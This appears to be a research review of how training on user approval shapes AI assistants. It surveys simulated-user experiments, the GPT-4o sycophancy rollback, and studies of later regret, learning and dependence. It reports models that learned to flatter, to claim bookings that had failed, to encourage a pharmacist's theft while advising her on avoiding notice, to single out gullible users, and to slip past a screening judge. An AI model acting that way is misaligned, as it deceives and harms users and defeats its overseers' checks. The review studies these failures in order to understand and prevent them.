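Williams and colleagues used AI judges during training to study what a model learns from users whose approval is a poor guide to their interests. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Another language model played the user in conversations of one or two turns and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The conversations began from about 128,000 invented situations in four settings. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle.

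| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as to drink or steal | To encourage the wish and leave out its consequences |
| Booking help | An apparently successful booking, although the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | To play down the dangers so that the user went ahead |
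| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem said she was thinking of selling medicine from the pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model praised the plan, called it borrowing, and advised her on avoiding notice.

The booking setting comes close to isolating the bias term. The user gives a high rating because the response reports a successful booking and they expect a trip. But the tool call failed, so the holiday is cancelled and the response's true later value is low. Rating more carefully wouldn't help, because the user can't see the failed call.

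In the setting with risky actions, the user acts during the conversation and then rates what follows. The reward therefore does reflect a consequence of the action, but only the pleasant early one. The model had an influence incentive, meaning that it earned more reward by changing what the user did.

At first, every simulated user could be won over in these ways, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed users who rewarded harmful encouragement with users who rewarded honest advice. The background notes described the first group as gullible or overdependent and the second as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and behave properly with everyone else.

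This result follows from the contextual bandit setup. The context included the notes about the user, so the ratings of the other 98% did not dilute those of the vulnerable minority. To earn high ratings from both groups, the model had to tell them apart, encouraging the minority and being honest with the majority.

The model could also use a clue unrelated to gullibility. It learned the harmful behaviour faster when the researchers split users equally between the two types and marked the vulnerable ones only by a preference for red over blue. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to identify the type from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

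Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the harm. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, but this had little effect. They also had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and reject harmful ones before training. In one version it followed a general instruction, in another a written list of principles, and in a third a five-point scale of harm. A fourth version used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

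The judges recognized most of the open encouragement in the therapy and political settings, but the model still learned harmful behaviour there from borderline conversations that passed the screen. In the booking setting, the judge was told that the user could not see the tool calls and that hiding an error was deception. Screening there stopped the model from falsely claiming bookings, but the model learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, which the judge often let through. A written principle can thus stop the behaviour its author anticipated without removing the incentive behind it.

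Standard tests revealed little of the problem. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they did not differ from the starting model's. Adding safety examples improved the scores even where the harm remained. The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful replies by citing the user's well-being, so a stated concern for the user's future is weak evidence that the concern shaped the answer.

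The experiment's relevance to real assistants depends on how many real users resemble the simulated ones. The booking tool failed every time, and risky actions reliably led to good experiences, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They argue that the exact number of such users matters less because the 2% result shows that a small group is enough to create the incentive. That argument is fair, but it doesn't establish how often the harm would occur. Ratings from real people, such as user feedback on Anthropic's Claude.ai, are better evidence of that.

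The models are also from 2024 and were small even then, although the same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training over up to ten steps did not produce much more harm than training over one or two. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, so we can learn little from this result about longer horizons.

The experiment also does not settle where sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, comes from in ordinary assistants. Williams and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs and gave some evidence that RLHF contributes. It remained unclear how much of the tendency was already present after training on large amounts of text. In the political setting, agreement was high before the new training began and rose further during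 it, so approval training can strengthen sycophancy without being its only source.

A user study by Wen and colleagues (2024), which the same paper cites as supporting evidence from real people, found that RLHF can also lead models to mislead paid annotators about whether factual and coding answers are correct.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

Later evidence came from an update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

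In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

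The explanation fits the decomposition well. If the main reward penalizes flattery and the thumbs data reward it, a small increase in the weight on the thumbs data can turn a net penalty into a net reward. This can happen even though, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something went wrong. In an invented case, a flattering reply gains 1 point from the thumbs data and loses 0.5 from the main reward. Its total is negative when the thumbs data carry 30% of the weight (0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05) and positive when they carry 40% (0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10).

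But OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. Each change had looked beneficial individually, and memory may have made the flattery worse in some cases. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

It is also unclear how new the use of such ratings was. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes the thumbs signal as new in the update, but OpenAI had written days earlier that it teaches its models with user signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Ryan Lowe, an InstructGPT researcher who had since left OpenAI, took the update to be the first with an additional reward from thumbs data. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes him as saying that including any thumbs-up data was risky, because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

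The review before the launch shows the limits of averaging in a real case. OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results looked good, as did most automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy specifically. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision. The episode is modest evidence for trusting expert judgement over user approval, because the testers noticed a change in tone and style but did not identify sycophancy or predict its effects.

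The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the update was released, but the combined rewards favoured something else, and no test before release checked the model against that rule. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how closely models follow their developers' specifications, cites the update as an example of a model departing from its specification. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

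The flattery was so obvious that the company acted within days. If the model had flattered only a small group of susceptible users, as in the simulations, average ratings and public complaints would probably have revealed much less.

OpenAI also said it would revise how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Users asked several weeks later can report consequences that nobody could see when the answer appeared. OpenAI did not say in its announcement when it would ask users, or how it would trace a later judgement back to the responses that led to it.

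## Users' later decisions and regrets

OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction matters only if users' later judgements differ from their first ones. A direct test would ask people to rate the same advice when they read it and again after acting on it, and would record what happened in between. Only one of the four studies discussed here collects both ratings, and it has eight participants. The other three cover parts of the question: whether people follow the advice, whether flattery changes how they see a quarrel, and how users rate conversations they later regret.

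### The same answer, rated twice

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a Chrome extension that prompts people to rate answers from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and to reconsider those ratings later. If a conversation falls into one of nine topics on which people tend to act, such as travel, shopping or homework, a pop-up requests ratings on five-point scales. If the user later opens a Gmail message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, BITE displays the original exchange and prompts the user to say whether they would now rate it differently. The researchers give the example of a booking confirmation for a trip planned with ChatGPT.

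Over two weeks, the extension captured 182 conversations. In 71 of them, the user gave both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

| Scale | Ratings that changed | Up | Down | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
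| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

The second judgement was less favourable on average on every scale. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 pairs, rose in 8 and stayed the same in 31. Only the shift in trust has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a shift at least this large if ratings had no real tendency to move in either direction.

This is very thin evidence. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, which would give a p-value far below 0.001 if each conversation counted as a separate observation. The reported p-value of 0.068 is what the standard approximation gives for four values that all fell. The tests therefore seem to compare a handful of participants' averages. That is reasonable when one person supplies many ratings, but it leaves very little data. Five independent tests would also produce at least one result below 0.05 by chance about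 23% of the time.

The study had no comparison group that rated again after two days without a related event, so it can't separate the effect of consequences from the effect of time or of being asked twice. One participant said the repeated surveys made her more aware of how readily chatbots praise people, and she became more critical as a result.

The email is also a rough sign that something happened. BITE requires the email and the conversation to share more than half of their combined vocabulary. Few booking confirmations would overlap that much with a long chat, so the rule may favour emails that repeat the chat's text. Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations, and 44 hours is probably too soon for most students to have a grade, let alone know whether they learned anything.

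The interviews are more informative than the averages. An estate agent relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and repeated it confidently in an email to colleagues. One of them told her that the policy had been repealed, and she lowered her rating after confirming this elsewhere. Another participant followed a recipe that had looked useful, but she found parts of it confusing, looked for help on YouTube and ended up with less food than she expected. She had not rated that conversation through BITE. By contrast, a teaching assistant who had discussed a school project with a chatbot raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers.

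If the policy had already been repealed when ChatGPT described it, the estate agent's first rating was wrong, and a rater with time to check could have caught the outdated information immediately. The cook found the recipe's faults only when cooking it. Better fact-checking would fix the first kind of error, but the second requires waiting for the consequences or simulating them. A fall in ratings after two days combines both kinds, so it overstates how much a rater could learn only by waiting.

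### Advice that people follow without feeling better

Decisions about jobs, health and relationships take longer than two days to play out. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) checked back with participants after two to three weeks. The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, with the model's instructions varied between groups, and a control group talked about hobbies. Participants rated the advice right after the conversation and said whether they intended to follow it. About 95% returned for the follow-up.

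By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who also received suggestions. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. An AI judge estimated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommendation was, and how often people followed the advice did not clearly vary with these estimates.

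People do not follow whatever a chatbot suggests. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants were much less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, job stress and similar matters into one well-being score. People who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group right after the conversation and about the same at the follow-up. They were also no more likely than the hobby group to say that the advice they followed had made them feel better.

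People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but the gap was at least as large among people given suggestions about their hobbies. This may be because people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and start to feel better. Some participants may also have given positive answers to both questions because they thought the researchers wanted them.

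Measuring well-being only at the end of a conversation can overstate the lasting benefit. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), participants had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot, and their momentary well-being improved. Luettgau and colleagues also found an improvement after the hobby conversations, but it had largely faded two to three weeks later.

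The first ratings partly predicted what participants did later. Participants' stated intention to follow the advice strongly predicted whether they later reported doing so, and they more often followed advice that had surprised them. Their ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was added no detectable predictive power. This doesn't make those ratings worthless, because intention probably already reflects much of what people think of the advice. But a person's immediate reaction can predict whether they will follow advice without predicting whether the advice will help.

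Developers who want a delayed signal could reward a model when users follow its advice, but this would count advice as a success even when it left users no better off. The groups that discussed problems followed advice 16 percentage points more often than the hobby group and ended up no better off. The reward could also favour flattery. An overall sycophancy score did not predict whether people followed advice, but when the researchers looked at its components afterwards, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice. This finding is exploratory and may reflect the kind of person who draws flattery out of a chatbot. If it holds up, rewarding a model for advice that people follow would create the same incentive to influence users that Williams and colleagues produced with simulated users.

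The trial has gaps that limit what it can show about regret. Participants reported their own behaviour, and the researchers did not check it. Participants also did not rate the advice again on the original scales, so we can't tell whether their opinion of it had changed. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so there is no comparison with people who got a friend's advice or none. A second model screened GPT-4o's replies and replaced harmful ones. Few replies needed replacing, since a later manual review judged only 0.09% of them potentially harmful, but an ordinary user would not have that protection. Each participant had only one 20-minute conversation, which can't represent months of daily use.

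### Flattery and the person who later judges it

A delayed rating is useful only if the user can still recognize bad advice. Experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a flattering answer can weaken this ability.

The researchers first measured how common flattery is. On general requests for advice, 11 leading models endorsed the user's actions about 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had ruled against the writer, but the models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

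Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that took one of these two stances. Participants in all three then answered questions on seven-point scales.

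In the live conversations, people who talked to the endorsing model came away about one point more convinced that they had been in the right than people who talked to the critical model, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's responses about half a point higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

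In one of the experiments, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants gave lower ratings to replies they believed came from an AI, but those replies influenced their view of the conflict just as much. A user's scepticism about AI can therefore lower a reply's rating without reducing its influence.

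Cheng and colleagues measured everything immediately after the reply or conversation, so the experiments don't show how participants judged it later. "Dependence" in the title refers to greater trust and a stated intention to return, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone did return. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as agreement. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants who declined to apologize may have owed no apology.

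Even so, the experiments give a reason to doubt that users will rate a flattering answer lower if they are asked later. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister, hears that he was right and doesn't call her. A month later they are still not speaking. If he now believes even more firmly that the quarrel was her fault, he may take her silence as further proof and rate the advice as highly as before. Participants often described the models that sided with them as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and if he sees the chatbot that way too, he would be less likely to suspect its advice.

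### Approval and regret on Claude.ai

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025 and found some users who regretted the outcome and others who remained convinced. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors were at the University of Toronto.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values or does next, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare this to a doctor, who always has the potential to disempower patients by controlling their prescriptions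 and much of what they understand about their illness, but who does not disempower them if the doctor is good.

A language model rated each conversation for three forms of potential harm, from none to severe. Where it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. The table combines these results with users' ratings from a separate sample, described below.

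| Form | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Actual cases | Approval with potential | Approval in actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on the AI for all moral judgements | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found | Above average | Well below average |
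| Action distortion | The user hands over many personal decisions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind varied by topic, appearing in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software development.

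In the actual cases of action distortion, people typically sent a partner, relative or love interest a message Claude had drafted, then came back and said that it hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. The actual cases of reality distortion included people who adopted conspiracy theories and then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of these users still believed the theories.

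Sharma and colleagues consider the rates of actual harm a likely lower bound, because users who regret something may never return to the conversation to say so. That is plausible, but classifier errors could also inflate the rates. The classifier's severity ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is good agreement but not enough to establish such small rates precisely. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about the rate reported for actual reality distortion.

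The ratings come from more than 500,000 Claude.ai interactions between late 2024 and late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each form of potential, conversations rated moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up than the sample as a whole. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't arise simply because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about software.

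The actual cases split. Conversations with actual reality distortion still received more approval than average, while those with actual value judgement or action distortion received much less. (The rated sample did contain actual cases of value judgement distortion, although the researchers found none in the December conversations.)

The researchers' definitions produce part of the difference in ratings between action distortion and reality distortion. They often identified action distortion by the user's expressions of regret, and a user who has just written that they regret listening to Claude is likely to click thumbs-down. Signs of actual reality distortion include gratitude, such as a user telling Claude that it had opened their eyes, and grateful users tend to click thumbs-up. The difference is therefore weaker evidence that users dislike bad advice once they experience its effects.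 It is more certain that regret can affect the rating when a user returns to the same conversation, while a user who never recognizes a false belief has no reason to mark the conversation down.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Each thumbs rating applied to the whole conversation, so it can't show which response the user approved of, and people who click these buttons may differ from those who don't. The researchers also didn't see how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer, and someone in distress might give a thumbs-up to any patient reply.

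### Would training reinforce the pattern?

Anthropic trains its models for more than pleasing users, so Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, such as ones where the user asks to be told what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each. The researchers then used best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores, so raising N gives a rough preview of what training against that reward model would encourage.

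The proportion of disempowering responses neither rose nor fell much as N increased. It should have risen clearly if the reward model had favored these responses, as the thumbs ratings did, and fallen if the model had consistently penalized them. The reward model sometimes picked a disempowering response when a better one was available, but it showed no strong overall preference.

This is somewhat reassuring about one reward model, because it suggests that training for honesty and harmlessness removed much of the preference found in raw user ratings. But higher scores alone would leave the behaviour roughly where it was, so the developer would need something else to reduce it.

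The test used artificial conversations chosen to provoke the problem, and the model that classified the responses was inconsistent. It sometimes classified the same advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". The researchers therefore think the true effects could be smaller than the measured ones.

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the thumbs ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer rather than short-sightedness. Someone who hates writing difficult messages may be glad to let Claude write them both now and a year from now. In the researchers' framework, deference is a problem only if it leaves the person with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that go against their own values. If the wish to defer is stable and informed, the thumbs-up reflects what the user wants, and the user would give the same verdict in a later survey.

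The Claude.ai data can't distinguish this from a preference that users would come to regret, because the researchers examined each conversation separately and did not follow users over time. Asking the same people again after several months would help, but only if they had spent some time making such decisions themselves and so had something to compare the arrangement with.

### Which judgement should count

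Gebreegziabher and colleagues treat neither of their two ratings as the correct one. One reason to favor the later rating is that it rests on more evidence. But the person giving it has seen only one of the ways things could have gone, and may no longer want the same things.

Luck can make the later judgement worse than the first. Suppose holiday insurance costs £40, and one uninsured traveller in 100 has an accident that costs £10,000. If an assistant advises travellers to skip the insurance, each saves £40 but takes on an expected loss of £100, so they lose £60 on average. After the holiday, 99 in 100 would say the advice saved them money, though an actuary rating it before the trip would have marked it down. If the assistant had advised them to buy the insurance, 99 in 100 would feel they had wasted £40.

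Collecting more thumbs ratings wouldn't help, because the share of satisfied travellers would stay at 99%. Recording how much each person gained or lost would help, because the average would approach the true figure of −£60, but this would take a large sample. In a group of 100 travellers, there is a 37% chance that nobody has an accident, and the advice would then look entirely good. Delayed ratings are least reliable for rare, serious harms, where a knowledgeable rater's forecast may be the best evidence available.

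Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it was predictable. Gebreegziabher and colleagues list it as a possible explanation for their participants' revisions. A traveller who slips on a hotel staircase may blame the assistant for not mentioning the stairs. If a developer trained on many such complaints, the model could learn to attach a warning to everything, because a warning would prevent these complaints whatever the outcome.

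One safeguard is to ask whether the new information was available when the assistant answered. If it was, as with a policy that had already been repealed, the lower rating is fair. If it wasn't, one person's bad result shows little about the quality of the advice, and the developer needs results from many people who received similar answers. Waiting doesn't help people judge some qualities. A person who has just read a condolence message can judge its tone at least as well as someone recalling it two days later.

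Changed preferences are harder to deal with because neither judgement has to be mistaken. The nurse who asked about opening a café may have wanted independence at 35 and a secure pension at 45. If she then regrets leaving her job, her aim has changed, and more facts about cafés would not settle which aim the advice should have served. Developers could prioritise values that a person holds steadily across many situations, which is close to how Sharma and colleagues define values. That would discount a passing mood but offer little guidance when someone's settled priorities change over a decade.

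The difficulty is greatest when the advice itself caused the change. The users who thanked Claude for confirming a conspiracy theory might still be grateful a year later. Counting their gratitude as a sign of good advice would reward the assistant for persuading them thoroughly. Researchers can partly check for this by giving similar people different answers at random and comparing them later. The man who quarrelled with his sister, for example, might have received either endorsement or criticism. If both groups end up equally satisfied with what they were told, researchers can't use satisfaction to tell which answer was better. They would then have to compare something else both groups care about, such as how many of them are on speaking terms with their families.

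## Users' later learning, dependence and well-being

Some effects of using an assistant, such as fading skills or growing attachment, build up over many conversations and barely show in any single one. To study these effects, researchers have to follow people over repeated use or test them after taking the assistant away.

Several teams have run randomized trials, which can compare how different versions of an assistant affect people. None of them varied the reward used to train the assistant, so no trial described here can show that a short reward horizon caused its results.

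### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms to one of three kinds of practice. The control classes used their notes and textbook. The "GPT Base" classes used GPT-4 through a chat window much like ChatGPT. The "GPT Tutor" classes used the same model and window, but the model had hidden instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Those instructions included the correct solution and common student mistakes, both written by teachers.

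*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Each AI group's figure below is the control average plus the estimated effect of that group's tutor.

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had almost no effect on exam scores.

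The students didn't notice the loss. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had done worse or learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better on the exam, although they hadn't. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic. The students gave these opinions at the end of the session, after the exam, so sitting it evidently didn't correct their impression, perhaps because a student who has practised one way can't see how she would have done after practising another.

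These answers resemble the biased forecast described earlier. If the students had rated how much each version of the tutor had taught them, they would have rated both too high.

Bastani and colleagues considered whether GPT Base had simply taught the students wrong mathematics. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and GPT Base answered it correctly only 51% of the time. Its errors clearly lowered practice scores but had little detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems. The researchers concluded that students did worse on the exam mainly because they had used the tutor as a crutch. That is plausible, but the analysis doesn't rule out that the errors contributed. For problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated exam loss was 0.035, too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

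An immediate measure can still pick the better design. In this experiment, a developer who compared the two tutors by practice scores would have chosen GPT Tutor, which also protected learning. The scores would have misled the developer only about whether GPT Base was better than a textbook. Approval might have ranked the tutors differently, since a student in a hurry may prefer the one that gives her the answer. Students had a reason to ask either tutor for answers, because practice counted towards their final grades.

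The exam followed the help in the same session, so it measured what students had learned that day. The sessions covered only about 15% of the term's mathematics curriculum. A year of such practice could do more damage, or students might learn to stop asking for answers once their grades suffered.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults who already knew how to program. They recruited 52 people to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone could search the web during the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

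The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the available marks. The paper gives the gap as 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67%. The largest gap was in questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although four people in the other group ran out of time on the second task.

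Unlike the students in Turkey, these participants partly noticed the difference in learning. The group without AI reported learning more, while some in the AI group wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they said this after the quiz, which may have shown them what they had missed. During the task, several thanked the assistant when the code worked. Ratings collected at that moment would probably have been good.

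Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
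| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

All of them had access to the same assistant, so the range from 24% to 86% reflects differences among the users. This doesn't show that asking about concepts protects learning, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been stronger programmers or more interested in Trio.

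The comparison between participants with and without the assistant is sounder, because the researchers assigned access at random. They suggest that mistakes are part of the explanation. The typical participant without AI had to resolve three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Most users want an assistant to prevent errors, and a rater who checks only whether the code runs would have no reason to rate it lower for doing so.

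The test covered about an hour with an unfamiliar library that the participants didn't need for their jobs. They received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as they could, which probably encouraged them to delegate. Shen and Tamkin note that the study also had no group with a human helper. A colleague who wrote the code on request might have reduced learning just as much, so the effect may not come from training on approval ratings.

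### Tutoring designs that avoided the loss

GPT Tutor prevented the harm but didn't improve exam scores over textbook practice. Other designs have done better. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in four areas of mathematics, in which 274 people got hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help. Gains were also higher with ChatGPT's hints than with the human tutors' hints in all four areas, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

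Part of the contrast with Turkey may arise because students in the control group there could consult their notes and textbook, which is a stronger comparison than no help at all.

Gregory Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, and his colleagues built a tutor that kept its messages to a few sentences and revealed one step at a time. According to The Hechinger Report, they also instructed it to encourage students to attempt a problem before it gave the answer. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* reports that Kestin credits these teaching methods for the tutor's success, since other developers had also given their tutors answer keys and failed. Kestin built the tutor, so he is not neutral about why it worked, but his explanation fits the result for GPT Tutor.

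It is harder to say how learning effects change with continued use. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many experiments, found no statistically significant difference between shorter and longer interventions, or between versions of ChatGPT. This gives no sign of a loss that grows with time, but a comparison across different courses and tests could easily miss one. Newer work points the other way. FutureEd discusses "Faster Completion, Less Learning", a June 2026 working paper that has not been peer reviewed, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the effort that leads to learning.

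The successful tutors ran on GPT-4, which had itself been trained on human feedback. Bastani and colleagues changed only the instructions and the information it received, and the exam loss nearly disappeared. In the essay example, the reward favoured writing the essay because nobody had scored the student's later skill. A teacher who already knows that ready-made answers hurt learning can put that knowledge in the prompt without changing the reward. In an ordinary chat window, the student has to know that she needs hints and choose to ask for them.

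### A month with a warmer assistant

Users' skills are fairly easy to test once the assistant is taken away. Dependence is harder to measure, because someone who uses an assistant every day may be attached to it or may simply find it useful. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) separates liking an assistant from wanting to keep using it, a distinction from addiction research.

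They identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, that was associated with seeking a relationship with the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts, they made five versions of the model. The warmest version expressed emotions, claimed personal experiences and showed an interest in the relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant. This gave finer control than a written instruction, and participants could not undo it through conversation.

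The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to a version of the model, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned the conversation topic, either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Most measures use a scale from 0 to 100.

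| Measure | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.40 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 points (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.53 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.04 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 points |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

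The 2.53-percentage-point rise in mood is relative to people who talked to a cold assistant, so it doesn't show that a warm assistant is better for mood than no assistant. The rise also shrank over the month. The estimated effect on emotional health was about zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a large benefit or harm to the average participant over four weeks is unlikely. A small group of vulnerable people could still have fared differently.

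In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people had come to like the relationship-seeking versions less and the relationship-avoiding versions more. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those commonly used in training, overestimate long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour.

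That conclusion is fair, but asking later would have reduced the preference for the warm versions without reversing it, since they were still ahead after four weeks. If both trends continued in a straight line, which nobody has tested, the gap would close after roughly another 12 sessions. A developer who counted returning users as a sign of long-term success might favour warmth even more strongly, because people who had used the warm versions were more interested in AI companionship afterwards.

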